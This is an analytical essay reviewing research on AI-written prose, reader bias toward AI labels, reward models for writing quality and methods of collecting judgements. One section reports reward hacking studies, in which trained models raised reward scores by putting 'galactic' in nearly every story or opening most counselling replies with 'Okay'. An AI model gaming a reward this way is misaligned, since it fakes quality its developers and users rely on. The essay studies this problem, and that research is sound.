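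Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under J. Taylor's, while readers who liked AI showed no such gap. An average over both groups can therefore hide the fact that some readers are judging the label.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did find a penalty for the AI label in a bigger experiment. Its 500 participants rated advice written by people or by a language model, under labels that were sometimes false. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for quality, and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60. But the true author mattered about twice as much. The model's advice averaged 4.05 and the human advice 3.46, regardless of label. If the two effects simply add up, the model's advice would still score about 0.3 higher if every text were labelled correctly.

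So the prejudice exists, at least for advice, and here it worked against the texts that readers otherwise preferred. Its size seems to depend on what people are judging. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made a sample of British adults think an article less accurate but had limited other effects. Of the earlier experiments it reviews, some found lower ratings of quality or credibility and others found no reliable change. Many of these experiments used volunteers from online panels, who may feel differently about AI than other people do.

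Readers can also think better of a text when they learn that a human wrote it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), learning that a report was entirely human work led one participant to find its author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". The paper compares this to the premium that shoppers pay for handmade goods. Other participants, though, thought better of a text after learning that AI had helped, because they credited the AI with making it clearer.

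### Blind judges can still guess

Some readers can recognise AI writing without a label. Russell's five readers did, and several of the MFA writers said they were used to spotting AI prose. So some of the experts who rejected the prompted passages may have guessed that AI wrote them and marked them down for it. One admitted in the interviews that "you want to always be picking the person".

The fine-tuned model's success fits this suspicion. Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts may have preferred the fine-tuned prose because it was better, or because it was harder to recognise as AI writing.

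Two pieces of evidence suggest that the experts were responding to the quality of the prose. If they had agreed mainly because they could all spot machine writing, they should have agreed less once it became hard to spot. Instead, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, rose from 0.41 on the prompted passages to 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. The two sets covered different authors, so the comparison isn't exact. The experts also criticised things that would be faults in anyone's writing, such as repeating one idea five times in a paragraph.

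Clichés explain only part of the experts' dislike. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram classifying a passage as machine-written and experts rejecting it. The rest could be due to other faults or to prejudice. Repeating Todasco and Cesare's experiment with trained writers would help to distinguish the two. Half the writers would be told that a person wrote every passage in the contest. If they still rejected the prompted passages about as often as the other half did, suspicion could hardly be the reason.

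General readers slightly preferred machine prose when the passages were unlabeled, which counts against dismissing it altogether. But they read one short passage at a time, so their choices can't show whether they would still like it after a month of reading it.

### The reader who only notices bad machine prose

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the editor Justis Mills tries to keep prejudice out of his argument by rejecting two common objections to AI writing, that its users are "tech bros" and that they are uncreative idiots. But he also claims that attentive readers will know when someone has used AI, and says he stops reading as soon as he suspects it.

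The commenter who accused him of confirmation bias was attacking the claim that people will know. Suppose that a reader comes across 100 machine-written posts, of which 40 are bad and 60 are fine, and recognises the machine in 90% of the bad ones but only 10% of the fine ones. The reader will notice 36 bad posts and six fine ones:

36 ÷ (36 + 6) ≈ 86%

This reader will sincerely report that 86% of machine writing is bad, when the true figure is 40%. Bad human posts that the reader mistakes for machine work will push the estimate higher. Reading more posts won't correct the estimate, because the reader will keep mistaking fine machine-written posts for human ones. The commenter concluded that blind tests are almost the only useful evidence.

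Mills replied that he was giving advice to people who don't see the problem in their own posts. He argued that telling them to use AI only if they are good at it would achieve nothing, because they think they are. He compared his advice to telling people not to go cave diving, which the few trained cave divers can safely ignore. The commenter did not object to it as advice. This seems right, since a warning can be useful even if the person giving it has misjudged how common the danger is.

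On the factual question, the blind tests partly support both Mills and the commenter. The five readers who misjudged one article in 300 are the attentive people Mills had in mind, and they coped even with articles designed to fool them. The four non-users, who were confident but wrong about half the time, are the people the commenter was worried about. The horrified MFA writer, who has excellent taste in prose but couldn't recognise a machine's writing once the machine had been trained on the right books, is perhaps the commenter's best example.

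Mills's habit of stopping early makes the bias worse. If he stops reading at the first suspicious phrase, he never finds out whether the rest was good. Another commenter on *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, who has had a keyboard shortcut for dashes since 2015, asked whether rejecting a text over a dash means admitting you can't tell good writing from slop. Someone replied that a reader loses very little by missing a random blog post but wastes time by reading an empty one. That justifies skipping the post, but not counting it as another example of bad machine writing.

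One commenter thought that people could gather evidence without a blind test by reading an unfamiliar model's writing over time and recording whether they come to dislike habits they didn't notice at first. This would capture the weariness that a single comparison misses. But readers who know a machine wrote the text may tire of it because they expect to. The test would be fairer if it mixed in pieces by one unfamiliar human writer without telling readers which were which.

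Another objection in the comments is to where the text came from: "If I wanted to know what an LLM thought I would ask one." A reader can object this way to a text that is accurate, well organised and pleasant to read, because the complaint is that they could have got the same content without the author. Others replied that most people will never think to ask, and that some users get much better answers than others. A blind test couldn't settle this, because it hides the source.

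## How vague preferences become training signals

A pairwise comparison records which of two texts a reader chose but not why. To train a reward model, developers have to turn many of these choices into scores.

The standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two texts' scores into a chance of winning:

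P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the readers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula gives each text one score, so it can't represent readers who want different things. Suppose A is one unit more polished than B, but B is one unit better in structure. Skimmers care mostly about polish, and close readers mostly about structure. A's lead for a given reader is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the weight that reader gives it. The last row is for a pool of 90% skimmers and 10% close readers.

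| Reader | Weight on polish | Weight on structure | A's lead | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Close reader | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Mixed pool | about 0.9 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 | 62% |

The training data don't usually record which kind of reader made each choice, so the reward model fits all the readers' choices together. It gives structure less than half as much weight as polish. Close readers would have to make up about 39% of the pool before B won more often than A. These numbers are invented, but general readers and experts split in a similar way over the prompted models' passages in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's contests.

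The next stage of training makes the imbalance worse. In a common method, the language model writes several answers to the same request. The software compares each answer's score with the group's average, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If the group were just A and B, A would score higher every time, although 38% of the pool preferred B. Unchecked, this could turn a 62% preference into a model that only writes texts like A. Developers usually slow the process by adding a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

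### What reward models overweight

Real reward models also give some easily visible features too much weight. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

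Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models scored answers with lists higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as often, so the models' preference for lists isn't a bias in the same sense as their preferences on length and jargon.

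Vagueness is the feature closest to a structural failure, and the reward models did badly on it. They preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This result is less reliable than the others because the questions were technical and the researchers judged the answers themselves. In the example they print, the vague answer also uses a series of short headings, so a preference for lists may explain part of the apparent preference for vagueness.

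Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet the people who judged the rewritten pairs mostly rejected jargon. A likely explanation is that, in ordinary answers, jargon often comes with knowledge of the subject. The annotators may have wanted the knowledge, but their choices also counted in favor of the jargon.

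Across all five features, answers with more of a feature did slightly worse with people (a correlation of −0.12) but noticeably better with a reward model (0.36). To correct this, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness, while length hardly improved and lists and flattery got slightly worse. This method also requires someone to name the fault first, which readers find hard.

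### Judging texts without obvious errors

Reward models judge pairs of answers much more accurately when one answer contains a mistake. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an accuracy of 95% on a standard test that includes factual errors and unsafe answers. To find out what remains when such errors are gone, they built a collection called WritingPreferenceBench.

To build a collection of preference pairs, researchers had 20 language models write in 51 genres, from poetry to product manuals, and discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions. Eleven trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the collection only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at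 least a point. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%.

Individual models' scores differed from these averages, though. One of the four reward models reached 62.6% in English, which is far too high to be luck on 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, so it tended to choose the text the annotators thought worse. The published table probably contains a copying error, because two reward models have identical English results in seven of eight categories. Leaving one of them out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

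Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style may require a reward model that reasons in words before it chooses. Their evidence is that one such model scored 81.8% in English, but the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Chatbots with built-in reasoning did no better than those without it. The study also controlled for length only loosely, since the lengths of the winning English texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing ones.

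Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found in *LitBench* that reasoning made a reward model worse. They collected pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people write from shared prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the winner had to be the later post, so it hadn't had more time to collect votes. At first the longer story won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

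A reward model trained on 43,827 of these pairs chose the more popular story in 78% of new pairs. The best chatbot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. Another reward model, trained to write out reasons before choosing, did so in only 72%. It learned from reasons written by GPT-4.1, so this experiment can't show whether good human reasons would have helped.

The 78% score may reflect what does well on that forum more than what makes a story good. When Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted votes, sustained first-person narration counted most strongly against a story, though it is a stylistic choice rather than a fault. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the model's top pick only 56.4% of the time, a small margin between stories ranked first and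 last out of 64. On a test built from edited drafts, the reward model did no better than guessing.

Reward models judge some qualities of a story better than others. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could pick the best of four stories, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best conventional reward model was right in 56.4% of cases where the stories differed mainly in fluency, but in only 44.2% of cases where they differed mainly in characterisation. Several models did worse than guessing overall. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the existing judges, at 66.3%.

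Most of the reward models also did worse when the right answer was a human-written story and the alternatives were machine-written. But the test assumes that the human story is better, and language models helped choose the other right answers before people checked them. A low score on this test may therefore mean that a reward model's choices differ from those of other models as well as those of readers.

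### Almost every story was "galactic"

A reward model's errors matter more when a language model trains on its scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model to write stories that would score well with LitBench's reward model (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The reward model's scores for the stories kept rising through all 200 rounds of training, but on a separate test of creative writing, the score rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

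Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The separate test may itself misjudge stories, but a galactic story for every prompt is clearly a problem even without a test. The model's written reasoning also changed. The share that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% at the start to 59% by the end, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

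In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to reply to people seeking counselling, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' choices. The model developed a less obvious habit of beginning replies with "Okay", and the share that did so rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a reward model that scores one reply at a time is unlikely to mark it down. A repeated plot is hard to notice in a single story for the same reason. Including earlier replies from the conversation in the reward model's input didn't prevent the reward hacking.

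Baldo and colleagues tried to stop such habits as they appeared. Every five rounds, another language model checked a sample of the outputs for repeated patterns that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote a penalty for any new one. This raised the best score on the story test to 62.1, and the final score was still 60.5.

They also tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the known habits. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), and a model trained on it exploited mostly different habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues predicted much the same for stock phrases.

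### Automated judges of fiction

An automated judge can replace both the readers and the reward model, but a judge that agrees with readers on one set of stories may not agree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge built from several Llama and Qwen models. Its ratings of human-written stories and 2023-era machine stories correlated reasonably well with people's ratings (0.646). The researchers then gave it 60 pairs of newer stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and one by an older or more conventional model.

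Seven students of English and psychology read the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity. They favoured the reasoning model's story in 58.0% of these choices, and the judge favoured it in 89.0%. When the researchers averaged the judge's scores for the five qualities, the reasoning model won 59 of the 60 pairs.

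The difference between 89% and 58% doesn't directly measure the judge's error, because if readers had split 58 to 42 on every pair, a judge that always picked the more popular story would have chosen the reasoning model every time. The stories by two DeepSeek models are better evidence. Readers were almost evenly divided on the five qualities, giving the reasoning model 52% of the votes, and preferred its story overall only 42.9% of the time. The judge still gave the reasoning model the higher average in 19 of 20 pairs.

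The judge also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models did write shorter sentences. The judge may have been responding to a surface feature, but readers' overall preferences leaned the same way (−0.59, reported in an appendix), so it may have applied a real preference too uniformly.

Readers hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. Alpha was about 0.72 when people used the same rating scale on the earlier stories, which differed much more in quality. Seven readers and one story per model for each prompt are too little data to tell which stories were better. But the study shows that a judge can be very consistent where readers are divided, and a model trained on the judge's scores would get no signal that readers disagreed.

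The training that makes a chatbot helpful can also affect how it judges writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models through the stages of their training. The models' own writing became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories barely increased when they acted as judges. Their judgments did become more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first. When asked which text was "more creative", the trained models no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

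### Pay, averages and effort

Nathan Lambert thinks that developers could train a model to be a great writer, but that much of their current process works against it. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that style competes with many other goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, and is harder to measure than most of them. Developers also design for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is, so quirks that one group loves and another dislikes tend to disappear, as the close readers' preferences did in the mixed pool.

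Pay may add to this. Lambert says that people who create training data often earn a fixed amount per item, while good writing often takes longer to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, paid most of their judges $1 per comparison, which came to $15 an hour if each took four minutes and $30 if each took two. Rereading a difficult passage therefore lowers a judge's hourly pay, so judges will choose a text that is clear at a glance over one that rewards rereading. Lambert gives no data on how large this effect is. Developers could measure it by paying half of their judges by the hour and checking whether the two groups choose differently.

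He also blames training that makes models neutral. He thinks the best writing openly takes a position, and chatbots learn not to express strong opinions. He suggests that the best writer relative to its overall ability may have been the original Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which alarmed many users before Microsoft restrained it. He admits that this is a scary place to start. Neutrality would help explain the balanced sentences that commit to nothing, though a model can take a firm position and still argue for it badly.

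A simpler explanation is that developers put less effort into writing than into tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Sam Altman gave this explanation for GPT-5.2's clumsy prose and said OpenAI made the choice "for good reason", according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed researchers, writers and data workers for an article in *The Atlantic*, also found that good writing isn't a business priority. Lambert agrees that there is little money in it. He says OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose than other models but was too slow and expensive to keep.

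Effort and measurement are hard to separate because developers tend to work on what they can measure. But effort alone would not have fixed the galactic stories, which got worse on the outside test as training continued. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct answer stays correct however long training runs. By 2026, Lambert himself doubted that developers were simply ignoring writing. In the Interconnects article about his textbook, he says that writing is a hard skill with little good training data.

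Some of the effort developers do make goes into measuring the wrong things. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026), a paid "Writing Evaluator" describes having to count exclamation marks to assess tone and grade fan fiction on factual accuracy. Sun thinks this is the easiest part of the problem to solve, since developers could ask more sophisticated readers to set the criteria. She is less optimistic about another obstacle, which is that good writing draws on experience of real life.

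### Training for taste

In 2026 some developers began to say that their models had taste. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful and creative" in professional work, and a spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* that this meant matching what "an experienced practitioner in that domain" would consider great work. This definition is more useful than most because it specifies whose judgement counts. But Anthropic was talking about interfaces, slides and documents, and it didn't explain in the quoted statements how it measured the improvement. The investor Hunter Walk told Axios that "taste" had become a buzzword and lost all meaning.

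Altman said he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, but he didn't say how OpenAI would judge this. Earlier, he had said he was "really struck" by a story from a model OpenAI had trained for creative writing, and people on social media mocked him for it. A pairwise comparison would count each reaction as one vote.

One alternative is to replace readers' choices with a list of criteria. *POLARIS* (2026) objects that a reward model reduces a story's quality to a single number, and that its scores become less reliable as the model in training writes stories unlike those the reward model learned from. The project instead has an automated judge separately assess narrative arc, pacing, excessive summary and other aspects of a story. The list at least includes structural failures. But the training software still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how much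 each criterion counts. Such a list also rewards only what its writers thought to include, as Baldo and colleagues point out.

A newer lab has made better writing its main aim and regards the sameness of AI prose as a training problem. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) reviews a model from this lab. The reviewer found its writing less predictable but not necessarily better, though this is only one writer's opinion of one model.

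Choosing better judges, as Anthropic's definition implies, should help with preferences that lay readers don't share. In the invented example, a pool of only close readers would pick the better-structured text 77% of the time. But choosing better judges wouldn't be enough by itself. The model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, who are experienced practitioners, still learned to begin most of its replies with "Okay".

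## Collecting judgements that capture what readers cannot name

Even an expert judge can report only what the task allows. A psychologist who has to pick the better of two replies can't object that both begin with "Okay". The table compares the main ways of collecting judgements.

| Method | What the reader does | What the data contain | Faults that show | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
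| Overall score | Rates one text | A number | Anything bad enough to lower the rating | What is wrong, and where |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two texts | A win and a loss | Differences the reader senses but can't explain | Faults that both texts share |
| Rationale | Explains a judgement | A few sentences | Faults the reader can name | Absences and misidentified causes |
| Rubric | Rates a text on a list of criteria | Several numbers | Faults on the list | Faults nobody listed |
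| Span marking | Highlights faulty passages | Locations | Faults in particular sentences | Missing material |
| Editing | Repairs the text | Versions before and after | Faults the reader can fix, named or not | Faults that would take a new text to fix |
| Reading a set | Reads several texts by one model | A list of habits, or a choice between sets | Repetition across texts | Faults that occur once |

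### Scores and choices

Scores are quick to collect, but readers use the same scale differently. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 trained writers to score and edit machine-written paragraphs. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10, and another's was 2. The researchers adjusted the scores so that every writer had the same average and spread. The adjustment is fair only if all the writers received equally good paragraphs.

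Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because a harsh reader and a generous one can still prefer the same text. But a reader who compares the first two versions of the bread paragraph will probably pick the second, and that choice will count as a win for a paragraph with no substance. A "both are bad" option would at least let the reader reject both.

Some projects ask readers how strongly they prefer the winning answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale for this, but developers still reduced the ratings to wins and losses for training. Lambert also warns that the opening of an answer can influence the choice too much. This matters most for essays and stories, which often go wrong after the opening.

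### Can a written list replace the reader?

A reader's reasons can include a complaint that an editor can check, but the jam experiment suggests that asking for reasons too early may change the judgement. A rubric, or list of criteria, makes readers consider things they might otherwise skip, such as whether the argument is coherent. But *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) points out that good work can succeed in ways nobody writing the list anticipated.

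Experts also make mistakes when they write rubrics. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics for tasks other than writing. Ten gave more of the score to requirements that a separate panel of experts considered less essential.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely written criteria can reproduce people's judgements. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including votes on Reddit stories, magazine selections and the acceptance of academic papers. Language models proposed criteria that might predict the judgements, then scored the texts on them. One program predicted the judgements from these scores and some simple automatic checks. A second program also read the texts and learned directly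 from past judgements. If the criteria had captured everything, the second program would have had no advantage over the first.

For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached an AUROC of 0.665 and the second program reached 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing. The criteria therefore captured about 57% of what was predictable ((0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5)). Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score by less than 0.06, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668.

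Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with taste, because the second program can also learn from features irrelevant to quality. When the researchers corrected for more of these, its projected score fell to 0.73. That would close much of the gap, unless the correction also lowered the criteria's score.

The criteria predicted experts' lists of the best stories as well as the second program did. Across the whole collection, the criteria tended to fall further behind the program when more people took part in each decision. A rubric may therefore stand in for a small panel of editors better than for a crowd. But experts' selections were often harder to predict by any method, which leaves less room for a gap between the criteria and the program.

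The two programs also ranked machine-written stories differently. The criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the second program favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the second program's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. No readers judged these stories, so the experiment can't show which program's rankings were better. A good critic might also have named qualities that the language models missed.

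Other results are more favourable to rubrics. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts agreed with 89.3% of an automated judge's rubric scores for creative writing. But they saw the scores and the judge's reasoning before deciding whether they agreed. People will defend a photograph they rejected a moment ago, so they can probably also justify a score they would not have given. A better test would have the experts score the texts first. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites evidence that rubrics can score essays as well as detailed human-written ones if researchers refine them against essays that people have already scored. Researchers would still need to collect those human scores first.

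### What an edit records

Editors can highlight a passage without agreeing on a name for its fault, but highlighting works poorly when a fact is missing, because there are no words to highlight. They can instead edit the passage to add the fact, which doesn't require naming the problem either.

To study such edits, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built a collection called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). They took paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4o turn each into a question. Three models then answered the questions, producing 1,057 paragraphs that averaged 205 words. They instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

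Eight writers first edited 200 of the paragraphs and described each fault in their own words, which produced 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. The 18 writers then edited the whole collection, making 8,035 changes, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the changes.

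The writers chose "other" for only ten edits. This suggests that the categories cover most faults a writer can fix by rewriting a few words, but the task gave the writers little chance to report larger faults.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they selected overlapped by 0.57 on average, but by only 0.23 when the labels also had to match. Two of them selected exactly the same words, "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called this a cliché and changed it to "The numbers stared back". The other called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Both edits removed the simile, so a model trained on either can learn that the paragraph is better without it, even though the writers labelled the problem differently.

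An edit can also be more specific than a label. One paragraph described a woman whose irritation turned into "a strange, disconnected calm". A writer explained the calm by adding that the noise meant "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour". A label such as "lack of detail" wouldn't show a model which detail to add. When a language model tried to repair the same sentence, it described the noise as hypnotic, which is more detailed but adds little.

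Edits are useful for training only if they improve the text. To check whether they did, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs (the original, another writer's edit and a language model's edit) without knowing which was which. The writer's edit came first in 65% of the rankings, and the original came last in 60%. It is therefore usually safe to assume that an edit improved the text, but some edits made no difference or made it worse.

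The model's edits ranked second on average, and did about equally well whether a writer or the model had chosen which passages to change. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* concludes that the main obstacle was rewriting, not finding the faults. However, the two conditions used different paragraphs, and a weak rewrite could hide the benefit of finding the right passage.

### Training a reward model on edits

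The same three researchers used the edits to train Writing Quality Reward Models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). They trained on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs in the version of LAMP they used.

The best of these models was trained on two tasks. In one, it was given both paragraphs and had to pick the edited one. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the model couldn't succeed by always picking the second paragraph. In the other, it was given only the original or the edited paragraph and had to predict the score the writer had given it. Each pair produced four training examples, two for each task. The training didn't use the writers' labels or any reasons.

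The researchers tested it on five collections of judgements. The table also gives the results for the AI detector Pangram, which isn't designed to judge quality.

| What the pairs contain | Pairs | Reward model | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human text and a machine text | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Long stories, with at least one by a machine | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| Original and edited versions of machine paragraphs | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% |
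| Two passages by people | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The reported overall accuracy of 74.3% is the average of the five results. Counting every pair equally would give about 70%. The first row is weak evidence about quality, because a detector got every pair right. The edited paragraphs are better evidence, because the reward model clearly beat the detector there. On passages written by people, OpenAI's o1 did slightly better than the reward model (68.7%) with no training on edits.

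The model predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance. It had learned from trained writers' preferences, which apparently didn't help it predict other people's. Some of the crowd's choices may also have depended on whether an answer was correct or useful.

In a further test, nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 machine drafts without knowing how each version was made. The versions were the original draft, the one of 20 automatic edits that the reward model scored highest, and another of those edits chosen at random. The highest-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the original drafts. The writers' rankings matched the reward model's scores on 66% of pairs overall. An individual writer's ranking matched 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time when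 they differed by half a point or less, so small differences in score are best ignored.

The researchers later retrained the model on paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, all scored 10, the maximum, and paragraphs by published creative writing students, all scored 7.5. When language models wrote from short prompts alone, the retrained model gave them median scores of 4.8 to 6.6, compared with 8.9 for prize-winning authors. The difference may be real, but the scores are weak evidence of its size because every paragraph by a prize-winning author in the training data had been given a 10.

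### What a paragraph edit cannot repair

The writers in the LAMP project could change phrases and sentences within one paragraph. The researchers chose this length partly to limit cost and tiredness. An editor working this way could delete the remark about repair at the end of the clockmaker story, but couldn't give the daughter a reason to refuse the watch. An editor who sees only an essay's conclusion also can't know that it contradicts the introduction.

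A reward model trained on these edits could therefore give a high score to every paragraph in a story that fails as a whole. Its 80.6% accuracy on long stories doesn't rule this out, because that test had only 144 pairs and the better stories may also have had better sentences.

Editors could instead work on whole texts, with permission to move, cut and add sections, but this would take much longer. The LAMP writers needed about three hours for 25 paragraphs, or seven minutes each, so an 800-word essay would take about 28 minutes even if only its sentences needed editing. Large repairs also produce less precise data, because when an editor replaces half an essay, the two versions differ in so many ways that comparing them is hardly more informative than any other pairwise comparison.

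### Repetition, memory and patience

Even a perfect edit of one text can't show that a model repeats a device across many texts. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the LAMP paragraphs, so a writer editing a batch of 25 would typically see it in three or four of them. One writer noticed a similar habit and emailed the researchers that the paragraphs kept using "seem to" before a verb. The writer called this inelegant but not technically wrong, so an editor could easily let it pass in a single paragraph.

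Researchers can also record what readers do instead of asking what they think. Bowdoin's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 650 people read the same AI-written story. Half were told that AI wrote it, and half that the author Jason Brown did. They rated it midway, then could give up money or do some work to finish it. People rated the story lower when they thought AI wrote it, but they spent as long reading and were willing to give up as much to finish it. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

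So prejudice may affect what readers do less than it affects what they say. But because everyone read the same story, the experiment can't show that people abandon bad prose sooner. Readers could also stop because they are satisfied. The best version of the bread paragraph, for example, answers the question in its first sentence.

Testing readers' memory might be a better way to detect empty writing. An hour after reading an essay, a reader could try to state its main point in one sentence. But people also remember less of very dense text, so a failure could mean that the essay said too much. Neither measure is ready to replace a reader's choice, but both are easy enough to collect alongside it.

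### Modelling one reader at a time

If readers want different things, a developer could train a separate judge for each reader. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to model nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Like literary criticism, scoring proposals depends on judgement that experts find hard to explain.

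One of their methods directly adjusted a small language model's internal numbers, using a few of an expert's scores and a description of that person's background. When the researchers added the expert's own account of how they scored proposals, the model's predictions became less accurate for seven of the nine experts, more accurate for one and unchanged for one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

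Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations. Another possibility is that a small model handles long descriptions badly, and a larger one might make better use of the same criteria.

The experts weren't entirely consistent either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. Every percentage reported for this test is a multiple of 12.5, so the test may have involved as few as eight scores.

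The adjusted models predicted technical validity much better than innovativeness (36.4% against 4.1%). Lin and colleagues say this is because innovativeness is subjective, but random guessing would beat 4.1% on any scale with fewer than 24 points. The models must have rated innovativeness consistently too high or too low, and a simple correction might remove much of that bias.

To study literary preferences, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, had 60 people each choose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs of 150-word passages, with three people judging each pair. The readers agreed only slightly (an average kappa of 0.14). A model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, while a model of the majority's choices reached 67.7%.

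The comparison is unfair to the majority model, so those figures don't establish that individual taste is easier to predict than shared taste. The researchers tested each personal model after every one of ten rounds of training and kept its best result on the same ten pairs. Someone who guessed at random on ten pairs, repeated this ten times and kept the best score would average about 74%. Selection probably raised the personal models' scores by less than that, because successive rounds of training give similar answers. The researchers also kept the majority model's best round, but they tested it on about 200 pairs at a time, so luck could raise its score much less.

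The readers had also completed a survey about their reading habits and tastes, but adding the survey answers did little to help the models predict the readers' choices. Collecting more of a reader's choices would therefore probably improve a model of that reader more than a longer questionnaire would.

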